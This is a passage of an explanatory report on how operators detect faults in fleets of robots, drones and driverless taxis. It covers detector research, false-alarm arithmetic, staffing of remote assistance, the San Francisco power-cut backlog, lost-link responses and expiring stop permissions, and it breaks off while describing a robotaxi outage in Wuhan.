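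Grambow and colleagues set the threshold for each measured quantity at the largest rebuilding error found in normal data that the network had not trained on. If an operator calibrates a detector this way on *N* independent normal samples, the next normal sample has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. An hour of normal data therefore gives about one false alarm an hour for each measured quantity. To get only one false alarm a day across 1,000 identical units, the operator needs about 1,000 unit-days of normal data, which such a fleet collects in a day. But one unnoticed fault in those data could set the threshold so high that the detector would never find that fault again.

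Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues are much less positive about autoencoders, which they say blur distinct movements into an average. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because the network had far more data in the assembly tasks. The car maker's data had one torque value per joint, five times a second, while the assembly tasks had many measurements at 100 times that rate. An operator that sends only sparse telemetry over a mobile network is closer to the car maker's situation, unless the detector runs on the unit itself.

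A world model is a neural network that predicts a machine's next state from its recent states and the commands it receives. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a second network that estimates properties such as the strength of each motor from the last 3.2 seconds of movement. The system raises an alarm if the predicted state is too far from the actual one or if the estimated properties are too far from their normal values. The researchers trained both networks entirely in simulation, varying the motors between 50 and 150 per cent of normal strength, so they needed no recordings of real breakdowns.

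Researchers tested the system on a real laboratory crane, which five people operated in turn. Of the 240 runs, 80 were normal. In another 40, something struck the load or its cable. In the remaining 120, the researchers slowed one of the three motors to 75, 50 or 25 per cent of its normal speed, or stopped it. They measured the crane's state once with precise motion tracking and motor sensors, and once with only ordinary cameras.

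Each detector was scored by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more faults with fewer false alarms. Raising alarms at random scored 0.17.

| Detector | Precise sensors | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical distance from normal readings | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Physics simulator, prediction error | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Strongest rival world model | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |

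The reported 26 per cent improvement is the rise from 0.61 to 0.77. On another standard measure, the F1 score, the gain with cameras was about 15 per cent. With precise sensors, AWARE was only slightly better than its strongest rival, so it mainly helps with poor data. The weak result for statistical distance makes sense because a swinging load passes through the same positions whether or not a motor is failing, and only their order differs.

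The two alarms caught different faults. The estimate of motor strength worked best when a motor was moderately weakened, and it settled about four seconds after the fault began. It was less reliable when a motor had stopped completely than when it ran at a quarter of its speed, probably because the network had never trained on motors below half strength. The prediction error caught most of the collisions and the severe motor faults. Using only cameras, the system identified the correct motor in 88 per cent of cases, which would help staff diagnose the fault as well as detect it.

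These results come from one crane, and the researchers left out runs in which something blocked a camera or the load moved out of view. They also warn that a healthy mobile robot could trigger false alarms by moving to different terrain. A delivery robot needs more motor power when it drives from asphalt onto gravel, and a detector trained only on data from asphalt might flag this as a motor fault.

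### Judging a scene from a picture

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text that can answer a written question about a picture. It is the only detector described here that might recognise a police cordon even if the operator has collected no pictures of one. It mainly needs a camera image and a well-worded question.

Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a small wheeled robot, described in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. One model writes a caption for the camera image, and another program marks the parts of the image that mattered most. A language model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo then classifies the scene as hazardous, as a conflict or as clear. The robot responds according to the type of hazard, for example by sounding a siren for a firearm or planning a new path round an obstruction.

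The paper's hazard-detection system was right in 114 of 125 trials, an accuracy of 91.2 per cent. The trials took place in a university workshop and corridor, and the hazards were large printed pictures that filled most of the camera's view. In a separate survey of 30 people, 22 preferred the robot with hazard detection and six were neutral. In the paper's summary, the accuracy figure is attributed to user studies with these 30 people, but their answers show that people liked the system and are not evidence of how often it was right.

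Large pictures in front of the camera are much easier to recognise than a real spill at dusk, so 91.2 per cent is probably optimistic for a street. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably judge scenes better. The delay is a more serious problem. Alerts took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds to arrive, with 84 per cent arriving within 14 seconds. In 14 seconds, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 21 metres. This delay is acceptable for reporting a blocked path to staff but too long for stopping the robot at a kerb.

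False alarms also add up quickly. This robot took a picture every five seconds, or 720 an hour. If the model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal pictures as hazards, each robot would raise about seven false alarms an hour.

Beddow and colleagues also tried a vision-language model on their crane, asking it to rate whether a person was handling the load or its cable. It missed 21 of the 40 collisions. It sometimes mistook background objects for the crane and missed small but visible movements, and its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers did not test it on the weakened motors because it processed only four images at a time. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. But a motor running at 75 per cent speed looks normal in any single picture, and four pictures taken close together would show little more.

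### Detectors on a production line

Most of these experiments took place in a laboratory, but *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that soldered cables to electric motors on a working production line in a South Korean factory. Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues all work for Neuromeka, which built the robot. In five hours and ten minutes, it made 108 motors, each with three soldered cables.

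The robot failed to insert two of the 324 cables properly and did not detect either fault. In both cases the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and then snapped in. While still vibrating, it briefly looked fully inserted, and the software recorded a success. A human operator found both faults during routine quality checks. Workers unloaded finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, so detection probably took about that long.

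The company then added software checks for eight kinds of fault and tested them by deliberately causing each fault. Of these checks, only the time limit on insertion was already in use when the robot made the 108 motors.

| Fault | How the software checks for it | Detection rate in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Motor of the wrong size | Measures its outline in the image | 100% |
| Foreign object or upside-down motor | Vision-language model compares two images | 98.3% |
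| Missing or wrong cable | Distance to the nearest normal image | 96.7% |
| Lamp failure or blocked camera | Average brightness of the image | 100% |
| Insertion ends too early | Success signal must last half a second | 100% |
| Insertion fails | Time limit | 100% |
| Soldering fails | Checks whether the cable drops back when released | 78% |
| Solder feeder fails | Error signal from the feeder | 100% |

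Each rate comes from 60 trials, some with faults and some under normal conditions. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60, so they may be the share of all trials judged correctly rather than the share of faults caught. If so, they don't distinguish missed faults from false alarms. Even a system that made no errors in 60 trials could have a true error rate of about 5 per cent.

The simplest checks did at least as well as the neural networks. A brightness average and a time limit both scored 100 per cent, because each checks for one fault the engineers already knew about. The vision-language model also did well, but its task was easier than on the crane. It compared a still picture with a reference picture of a correct motor, using a detailed list of what to flag. There was also plenty of time for the check, which ran while the robot was waiting to unload.

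The soldering check performed worst. Kim and colleagues had reused the detector for cable insertion, assuming that an unsoldered cable would drop back into its hole when the robot released it. They propose replacing it with a detector trained on solder joints, and still rely on people to inspect the motors for anything the eight checks do not cover.

The car maker's robots were also in normal service, but Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues analysed their data afterwards, so no alarm reached a maintenance worker in time to act on it. None of these experiments tested a detector on delivery robots, driverless taxis or drones in public use. The factory results suggest starting with a simple check for each fault that has already happened and adding a general detector for the rest. They provide little evidence of how many false alarms rain, crowds and changing routes would cause.

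### Comparing a unit with its peers

In a fleet, software can use the other machines working at the same time as a baseline for normal behaviour. If one robot uses 50 per cent more energy per kilometre than the others on the same streets, it probably has a fault. This comparison requires neither a model of the robot nor recordings of past faults.

Researchers who study swarms, large groups of simple robots without central control, developed an early form of this idea. In 2009 Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo based a method on fireflies, some species of which flash in unison. Each robot flashed its lights at regular intervals and adjusted its timing to match its neighbours. A robot that broke down stopped flashing, which allowed the others to detect it. The researchers tested this on real robots and in simulation. The flashes act as a heartbeat signal that neighbouring robots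 check instead of the operator's server, so this method also misses a robot that keeps flashing while it drives the wrong way.

In 2017, Danesh Tarapore, Christensen and Jon Timmis simulated robots that observed how their neighbours moved and classified each other's behaviour with an algorithm modelled on the immune system. The algorithm tolerates common behaviour and treats rare behaviour as abnormal, so the robots don't all look faulty when the whole swarm changes to a new task together. That would help with a weakness of both the box method and AWARE, which can mistake new work or new terrain for a fault.

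An operator with a central server can do the same with a median. For each unit, the software calculates

score = |*x* − *M*| / (1.48 × *D*)

where *x* is the unit's value, *M* is the median of the group and *D* is the median distance from *M*. The factor 1.48 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when values follow a bell curve. A median is better than an average here because one very faulty unit can drag an average towards itself, which makes it look less unusual.

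Suppose five robots normally use about 20 watt-hours per kilometre, and the software flags any score above 3. The table compares this rule with a fixed limit of 28 watt-hours.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | E | Flagged by comparison with peers | Flagged by fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E has a dragging brake | 20 | 21 | 19 | 22 | 31 | E | E |
| The same, in snow | 30 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 41 | E | All five |
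| Faulty update on all five, brake repaired | 30 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 31 | None | All five |
| Faulty update on A to D only | 30 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 21 | E | A to D |

Comparison with peers works better in snow. It still detects the dragging brake, while the fixed limit leads staff to inspect four healthy robots.

However, peers have to be comparable. A robot that works on a hill will always look worse than one on flat ground. The operator can limit comparisons to robots on similar routes, but this makes each group smaller and its median less reliable. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues compare each factory robot only with its own past, partly because the robots in the car maker's fleet differ in type, load and task.

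### When every unit has the same fault

Peer comparison fails when most of the fleet has the same fault, as the last two rows of the table show. When a bad update raises every robot's energy use by half, the median rises by half too, and no robot stands out. When the update reaches four of the five robots, the software flags the only healthy one. The immune-system method has the same weakness by design, since it tolerates whatever most robots do. The faulty Roomba update could have escaped notice this way.

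The fixed limit catches the bad update, but snow triggers it in almost exactly the same way. Energy readings alone cannot distinguish the two, so the software needs other information, such as the weather or when each robot received the update.

Operators can detect a bad update by releasing it to a few units first and comparing them with the rest. Suppose 50 units out of 1,000 receive an update that shifts some measurement by half a standard deviation. No single unit looks abnormal, but the shift shows up in the difference between the two groups' averages. By chance, that difference would vary with a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/950), or about 0.15 of the standard deviation for individual units, and the shift is more than three times as large. If all 1,000 units received the update at once, the operator could compare them only with the fleet's past data, and the weather or the workload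 might have changed since then.

Software can also count how many units look abnormal at once. If each of 500 drones wrongly reports a fault on 1 per cent of checks, independently of the others, about five will do so at any one time, and more than 15 almost never will. In Melbourne, where more than 50 drones reported that they were out of position, such a count could have produced a single warning about half a minute before the swarm moved out over the water. Because the expected number of false reports is fixed, the evidence of a real problem gets stronger as more units fail. Comparing each drone with its peers would have become less reliable as the flight went on, because once almost 400 drones had lost their connection, the few still connected would have looked abnormal.

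## How many machines and alarms can one person handle?

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is wrong on only one normal check in 1,000. Suppose an operator uses such a detector to check each of 1,000 units once a minute for ten hours. Those 600,000 checks produce about 600 false alarms, or one a minute. If five units develop a fault in that time and the detector catches 95 per cent of faults, it raises 4.75 real alarms on average, fewer than 1 per cent of the total.

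The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *nD* / (*nD* + *Nf*)

where *n* is the number of real faults, *D* is the chance of detecting each one, *N* is the number of normal checks and *f* is the false alarm rate. Because real faults are so rare, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Detecting every fault would raise the share only from 0.79 to 0.83 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could be wrong on only one normal check in about 126,000.

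False alarms also take up staff time. If a person needs five minutes to rule out a fault, 600 false alarms mean 50 hours of work, enough to occupy five people for the whole ten hours.

### Fewer and more useful alarms

Operators can deal with this flood in several ways. The table applies them to the same fleet, using the assumptions explained below it.

| Remedy | False alarms in ten hours | Share of alarms that are real | Effect on delay |
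|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0.8% | None |
| Two alarms in a row, independent errors | 0.6 | 88% | About a minute longer |
| Two alarms in a row, errors that tend to last | 150 | 3% | About a minute longer |
| Confirmation by a different check | 6 | 43% | A few seconds longer |
| Grouping linked alarms | 220 | 2% | Up to 30 seconds longer |
| Ranking by harm | 600 | 0.8% | Shorter for urgent alarms, longer for the rest |

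Requiring two alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the detector's errors are independent. A detector that raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks would then raise two in a row only once in a million pairs of checks. Waiting for the second alarm adds a minute, which hardly matters for a robot stuck at a kerb but is far too long for one that has driven on to a crossing.

In practice, errors tend to come in runs, just as lost heartbeats do. Rain on a camera lens, for example, can cause errors until it clears. If each false alarm has an even chance of recurring at the next check, the 600 false alarms come in about 300 runs, and half of those runs last long enough to pass the test. To get back to 0.6 false alarms, the operator would have to require ten alarms in a row, which takes at least nine minutes.

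A second check that fails for different reasons is quicker. For example, when a camera-based detector raises an alarm, software can immediately test whether the robot is still making progress along its route. The table assumes that this second check wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal units and, like the first, catches 95 per cent of faults. Because a fault has to show up in both checks, the operator misses about 10 per cent of faults instead of 5.

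Grouping alarms helps when one cause sets off many of them. The table assumes that 400 of the 600 false alarms come from 20 showers and network outages, each affecting 20 units, and that software combines alarms that start at about the same time in the same area. The software can avoid most of the delay from grouping by showing the first alarm at once and adding the others as they arrive. Grouping can also hide a real fault, which is a greater danger than the delay. If 20 robots go silent in a network outage and one has also tipped over, staff who dismiss the group will miss it unless the software later points out the robot that didn't come back online.

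Ranking alarms does not reduce their number, but it lets staff deal with the worst first. A sensible score multiplies the chance that an alarm is real by the harm each minute of delay would do, then divides by the time the alarm takes to handle. With this score, a 10 per cent chance that a robot is standing in traffic can rank above a near certainty that another is stuck behind a hedge.

Suppose alarms arrive at random, one a minute on average, and one person needs an average of 48 seconds for each. If the person handles them in order of arrival, the average wait is 3 minutes 12 seconds. If the person always takes the most urgent tenth first, those alarms wait only about 42 seconds on average, and the others wait about 17 seconds longer than before. But this works only if the data show the harm. After the collision in Tallinn in October 2026, Starship's staff apparently knew that a bus had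 hit their robot but not that passengers had fallen.

### How people treat alarms that are usually false

In 1995 the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, varying the share that were real. About 90 per cent of participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were real. The rest answered either nearly all of them or nearly none.

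If monitoring staff did the same in the example fleet, they would answer fewer than one alarm in 100 and miss almost every fault the detector had caught. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which did not include alarms that were so rarely real. But it suggests that an operator can make its monitoring worse by installing a more sensitive detector, because staff who get more false alarms learn to ignore the real ones.

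False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied the alerts that warn American air traffic controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond worse to the real ones. A likely reason is that controllers can see on the radar display whether two aircraft are converging. A false alarm probably damages trust much less if staff can dismiss it at a glance than if they need five minutes to investigate it, so it helps to show a camera picture and a map position beside each alarm.

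### Fan-out

Staff also answer units' questions, give them new instructions and free the ones that get stuck. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the time each intervention takes:

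fan-out = neglect time / intervention time + 1

If a unit can be left alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 41. After helping one unit, the person has time to help 40 others before the first needs attention again.

Olsen and Goodrich proposed two ways to measure fan-out directly. Researchers can keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials. Or they can give one person more robots than anyone could manage and count how many are working acceptably at any moment.

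Intervention time is harder to measure, because most of the effort is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether a person looking at a screen is working on a robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measured fan-out and the time robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate intervention effort. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out what else a person could do in the time a robot leaves free, such as managing more robots.

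A fleet can have a high fan-out and still be badly designed. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by making it drive more slowly. A robot can also appear to need no help while it drives quickly into a dead end. People who distrust a robot intervene before they need to, which shortens the neglect time. The intervention time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Researchers have reported fan-outs of up to about 12 to 16, well short of 41.

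The formula also assumes that units need help one after another, at convenient intervals. If each of the 41 units instead asks for help at random, after 20 minutes on average, and the length of each intervention varies around 30 seconds, the person is busy 90 per cent of the time. About four units are then waiting at any moment, and the average wait is about 2 minutes 20 seconds. With 20 units, the average wait is only 23 seconds. A fleet operator that needs quick answers therefore has to leave its staff idle for about half of their time, so that they have spare capacity when several units need help at once.

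Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) by adding waiting time to the intervention time. A vehicle may wait because the person is working out what it was doing, is helping other vehicles first, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each 30-second intervention also involves a minute of waiting, the fan-out of 41 falls to 14.

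When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times from a simulation of identical drones, the predicted number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting happened because people didn't notice that a drone needed them, which fits the experiments on declining attention. A highly automated system, in which people stepped in only for exceptions, should have removed most of the other waits, but the prediction still fell by 36 per cent. These percentages may not apply to delivery robots or taxis, but they suggest that a unit that alerts the operator when it needs help saves more time than a faster control panel would.

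### Seventy people for 3,000 taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on its cars to request human help instead of having people watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. When a car sends a request, an available assistant gives advice, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool.

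That is about 43 cars per person. Its closeness to the 41 in the example is a coincidence, since Waymo has published neither a neglect time nor an average intervention time. The 70 people also include a US team that handles collisions and talks to the police, and not every car is on the road at once.

Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, both mistake the number of people on duty for the number employed. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and sick leave. Jalopnik also puts Waymo's fleet at more than 3,800 cars by September 2026. If 70 people were still on duty, there would be about 54 cars per person, but Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure.

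The published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds of a person's time, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so its staff could answer at most three or four requests per ride on average. The actual number could be anywhere from almost zero to that limit.

On 3 February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The lorry company Aurora (2026) wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called such numbers potentially misleading and confidential. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions caused by unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent in 2022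 to about 6 per cent, but not how many interactions there were. Tesla left the question out of its reply and cited trade secrets.

Waymo gave the fullest explanation in its letter to Markey. It acknowledged keeping detailed figures by city and time of day to plan staffing. But it argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers.

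This is a reasonable objection to using the raw number as a measure of autonomy. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo did not give that figure either. It would have separated the important requests from the rest. Without the request rate and the time each request takes, nobody outside these companies can calculate how busy their staff are or how large a surge they could handle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

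### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, Waymo's staff faced more requests than they could handle after a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

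This timeline draws on the account Waymo (2026) filed with the state regulator (the CPUC) and on the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | First signals go dark; the cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
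| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5.28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move it |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move another car, which is blocking a crew on its way to a fire |
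| 5.53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly, as he had in June 2025, when dispatchers' calls during an earlier emergency got no effective response.

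Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. If so, routine requests from cars left fewer staff to answer dispatchers who needed a car moved.

Waymo took weeks to disclose how often its cars had stopped. Three days after the power cut, it wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that a backlog of requests had caused delays "in some cases". At a regulatory conference on 9 January, it declined to give the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). On 30 January it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, they could not continue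 without outside help.

These are counts of stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) wrongly refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo later told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. The company has not published how long the stops lasted, so the count does not distinguish a two-minute stop from an hour-long one.

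The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents. SFMTA considers its figures too low, because staff were dealing with the emergency rather than filling in reports. Traffic jams from the power cut would have caused some incidents anyway, but they are unlikely to account for a sevenfold increase.

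The service was suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo representatives said at the hearing that their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations first, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

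Koopman's description fits the timeline. The cars apparently worked as designed, requesting help when they were uncertain. Each request was reasonable for a single car, but a large part of the fleet sent the same one at the same time.

### How a queue of requests grows

Waymo has not published the real numbers, so this example uses assumed ones to show how quickly such a backlog can build up. If 70 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can clear 8,400 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random at 8,000 an hour, the average wait is about five seconds, even though everyone is busy 95 per cent of the time. Waits in a large pool stay short almost up to its limit because someone is nearly always about to finish.

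If 12,000 requests an hour arrive instead, the queue grows by 3,600 an hour. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait almost 13 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 6,000 an hour, staff need another 45 minutes to clear the queue, so the delays last more than twice as long as the surge. A pool with short waits on ordinary days may still be close to its limit. This supports city supervisor Myrna Melgar's comment that Waymo's support was adequate day to day but not for disasters.

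San Francisco's backlog must have been smaller than 1,800 requests. Only 829 cars operated in the area, and a car waiting for an answer presumably doesn't send the same request again, so the queue couldn't have held many more requests than there were cars.

Even the two-minute stops are hard to explain if 70 people were answering requests in 30 seconds each, because about 280 requests would have to be waiting. Perhaps a third of the cars were stuck at once, each request took longer than 30 seconds, or fewer than 70 people could answer. Waymo assigns each request only to assistants certified for that type of task, and those assistants also serve other cities. If 20 people were available for dark signals, 80 waiting requests would cause a two-minute delay.

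A stopped car can also block others, which may then need help too and lengthen the queue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed some Waymo cars blocking others in images of the power cut. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would have. If one car is blocking five others, answering it first frees all six. A system that treats each car separately may answer the five first, although none of them can move.

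Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. The company has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in such requests. At the hearing, its representatives said it had improved staffing for major incidents but did not say how many people it had added.

In the example with 12,000 requests an hour, marking the region would help most. Staff could keep up if it prevented just over 30 per cent of the requests. But cars that request fewer confirmations must cross more dark junctions without human help, so the change is safe only if most of the confirmations were unnecessary. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that they were, although the company did not say how many of those cars had received help.

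The alert lets staff act sooner but does not reduce their work. The queue grows by 60 requests a minute, so each minute sooner that staff act shortens the wait by about 26 seconds. Such an alert would probably have been most useful at about 5 p.m., before the ambulance set out.

Extra staff have to arrive early to make much difference. Suppose 30 more people log in after half an hour, when 1,800 requests are already waiting. The team of 100 can then answer 12,000 requests an hour, exactly as many as arrive. The queue stops growing but doesn't shrink, so every new request still waits nine minutes.

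## What should a machine do when contact is lost, and how can it be stopped?

When a link fails completely, staff can neither advise a unit nor stop it, so the unit has to follow rules its designers wrote in advance. The usual responses are to stop, hold position, return to base, land, or continue the task.

### Five responses to a lost link

Each response is dangerous in some situations, which the table lists for four kinds of machine.

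| Response | Pavement robot | Car on a fast road | Drone | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | It is on a road crossing | It is in a traffic lane | Its motors stop and it falls | It freezes in mid-step and falls |
| Hold position | It blocks a narrow pavement | It is in a traffic lane | Wind or a flat battery brings it down | Its battery runs out while it is standing |
| Return to base | It has to cross roads again | Its sensors are faulty and the way back is long | There is an obstacle or a headwind on the way | It meets stairs or a closed door |
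| Land, or sit down | Does not apply | Does not apply | People, traffic or water are below | Someone is close beside it, or it is on stairs |
| Continue the task | The fault that broke the link also affects its steering | The same, or a passenger needs help | Someone has closed the airspace ahead | It is carrying a load towards people |

A pavement robot that loses contact can usually just stop, because most of its route is away from traffic, but stopping partway across a road would leave it among the cars. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes eight seconds to cross a 12-metre road, so if it loses contact halfway, it needs only four more seconds to reach the kerb. A sensible rule is for the robot to finish any crossing it has started and not to start another.

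Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous on a fast road. At 80 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 75 metres to stop. On a bend or behind a lorry, that driver may not see a stationary car early enough. The car that has lost contact should instead continue to a hard shoulder or an exit. If the next exit is 2 kilometres away, the car must drive for 90 seconds without help.

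Many drones return to their launch point when they lose contact, which requires a clear path and enough battery. Wind can make the return flight much longer than the outward one. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second in still air covers 2 kilometres in 100 seconds with an 8 metre per second wind behind it, but takes 500 seconds to fly back against that wind. The software therefore has to keep calculating how much charge the return flight needs, so that the drone turns back or finds somewhere to land while it still has enough. The return route also has to be current. The Reaper that crashed in May 2017 followed a stored route that led away from its airfield.

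Most losses of contact last only seconds, so a unit can respond in steps. It might continue at first, then slow down, and then head for a safe place. The final step should be predictable, so that staff who have lost contact know where the unit should be and can send someone there. The Fire Scout and Shadow flights showed that staff also need an independent way to check that the unit went there.

### Stop commands and permissions that expire

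Staff may also need to stop a unit that is still moving. The simplest way is to send a stop command, which makes the unit brake. The command takes effect almost at once and the unit can confirm that it has stopped, but only if the link is working. This is a serious weakness because the same fault can break the link and make the unit stray. For example, a failing power supply might disable the radio and disrupt the navigation computer.

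A unit with a renewable permission may move only while that permission is valid. The operator's server normally renews it every second or so, and staff stop the unit by ending the renewals. Many trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver releases a handle or pedal.

With this design, the operator can calculate how far a unit can travel after the last renewal:

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

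where *v* is the unit's top speed, *T* is how long the permission lasts and *a* is the deceleration. A robot with a top speed of 1.7 metres per second and a 10-second permission travels at most 17 metres plus its braking distance. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, braking adds about 1.4 metres. A car at 80 km/h would cover 222 metres, plus about 82 metres if it brakes three times as hard as the robot.

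The bound holds only if a delayed permission cannot give the robot extra time. If the network delays a permission by 30 seconds and the robot starts counting when it arrives, the robot could travel another 51 metres. To prevent this, the robot can request each renewal and count the ten seconds from when it sent the request, so a reply that takes longer than ten seconds has expired by the time it arrives. The timer must also run separately from the navigation software, which might freeze, and be able to apply the brakes by itself.

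The drawback is that a network fault stops healthy units. The next table uses the network from the heartbeat example, which works 95 per cent of the time and has outages averaging ten seconds.

| Permission lasts | Distance at 1.7 m/s, before braking | Distance at 80 km/h, before braking | Needless stops per unit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8.5 m | 111 m | 283 |
| 10 seconds | 17 m | 222 m | 167 |
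| 30 seconds | 51 m | 667 m | 20 |
| 60 seconds | 102 m | 1.3 km | 0.9 |
| 120 seconds | 204 m | 2.7 km | 0.002 |

On this network, a 10-second permission would be unusable because every unit would stop 167 times a day. A two-minute permission would prevent nearly all of the needless stops, but a car that staff are trying to stop could travel 2.7 kilometres before its permission expired.

If the operator's server is down for longer than the permission lasts, every unit in the fleet stops at about the same time. A second server makes this much less likely if the two fail independently. If each is down for an hour a year, both are down at once for less than half a second a year on average. But a faulty update installed on both would still stop the whole fleet.

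When a unit's permission expires, the operator can have it finish a crossing or drive to the next exit, but this increases how far it can travel before stopping. For a pavement robot, the extra distance is a few metres and clearly worth it. For a car, it may be 2 kilometres, which is too far if the car is driving dangerously. Staff probably need an immediate stop for a single dangerous car and an order to pull over for all other cases. They should not be able to send the immediate stop to a whole fleet by accident.

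### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer gave that figure in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Carscoops (2026) puts the number at around 200 but does not say who counted them.

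Some of the cars stopped on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered round them (Zhang, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, 2026). Police said they began receiving reports from the public at 8.57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

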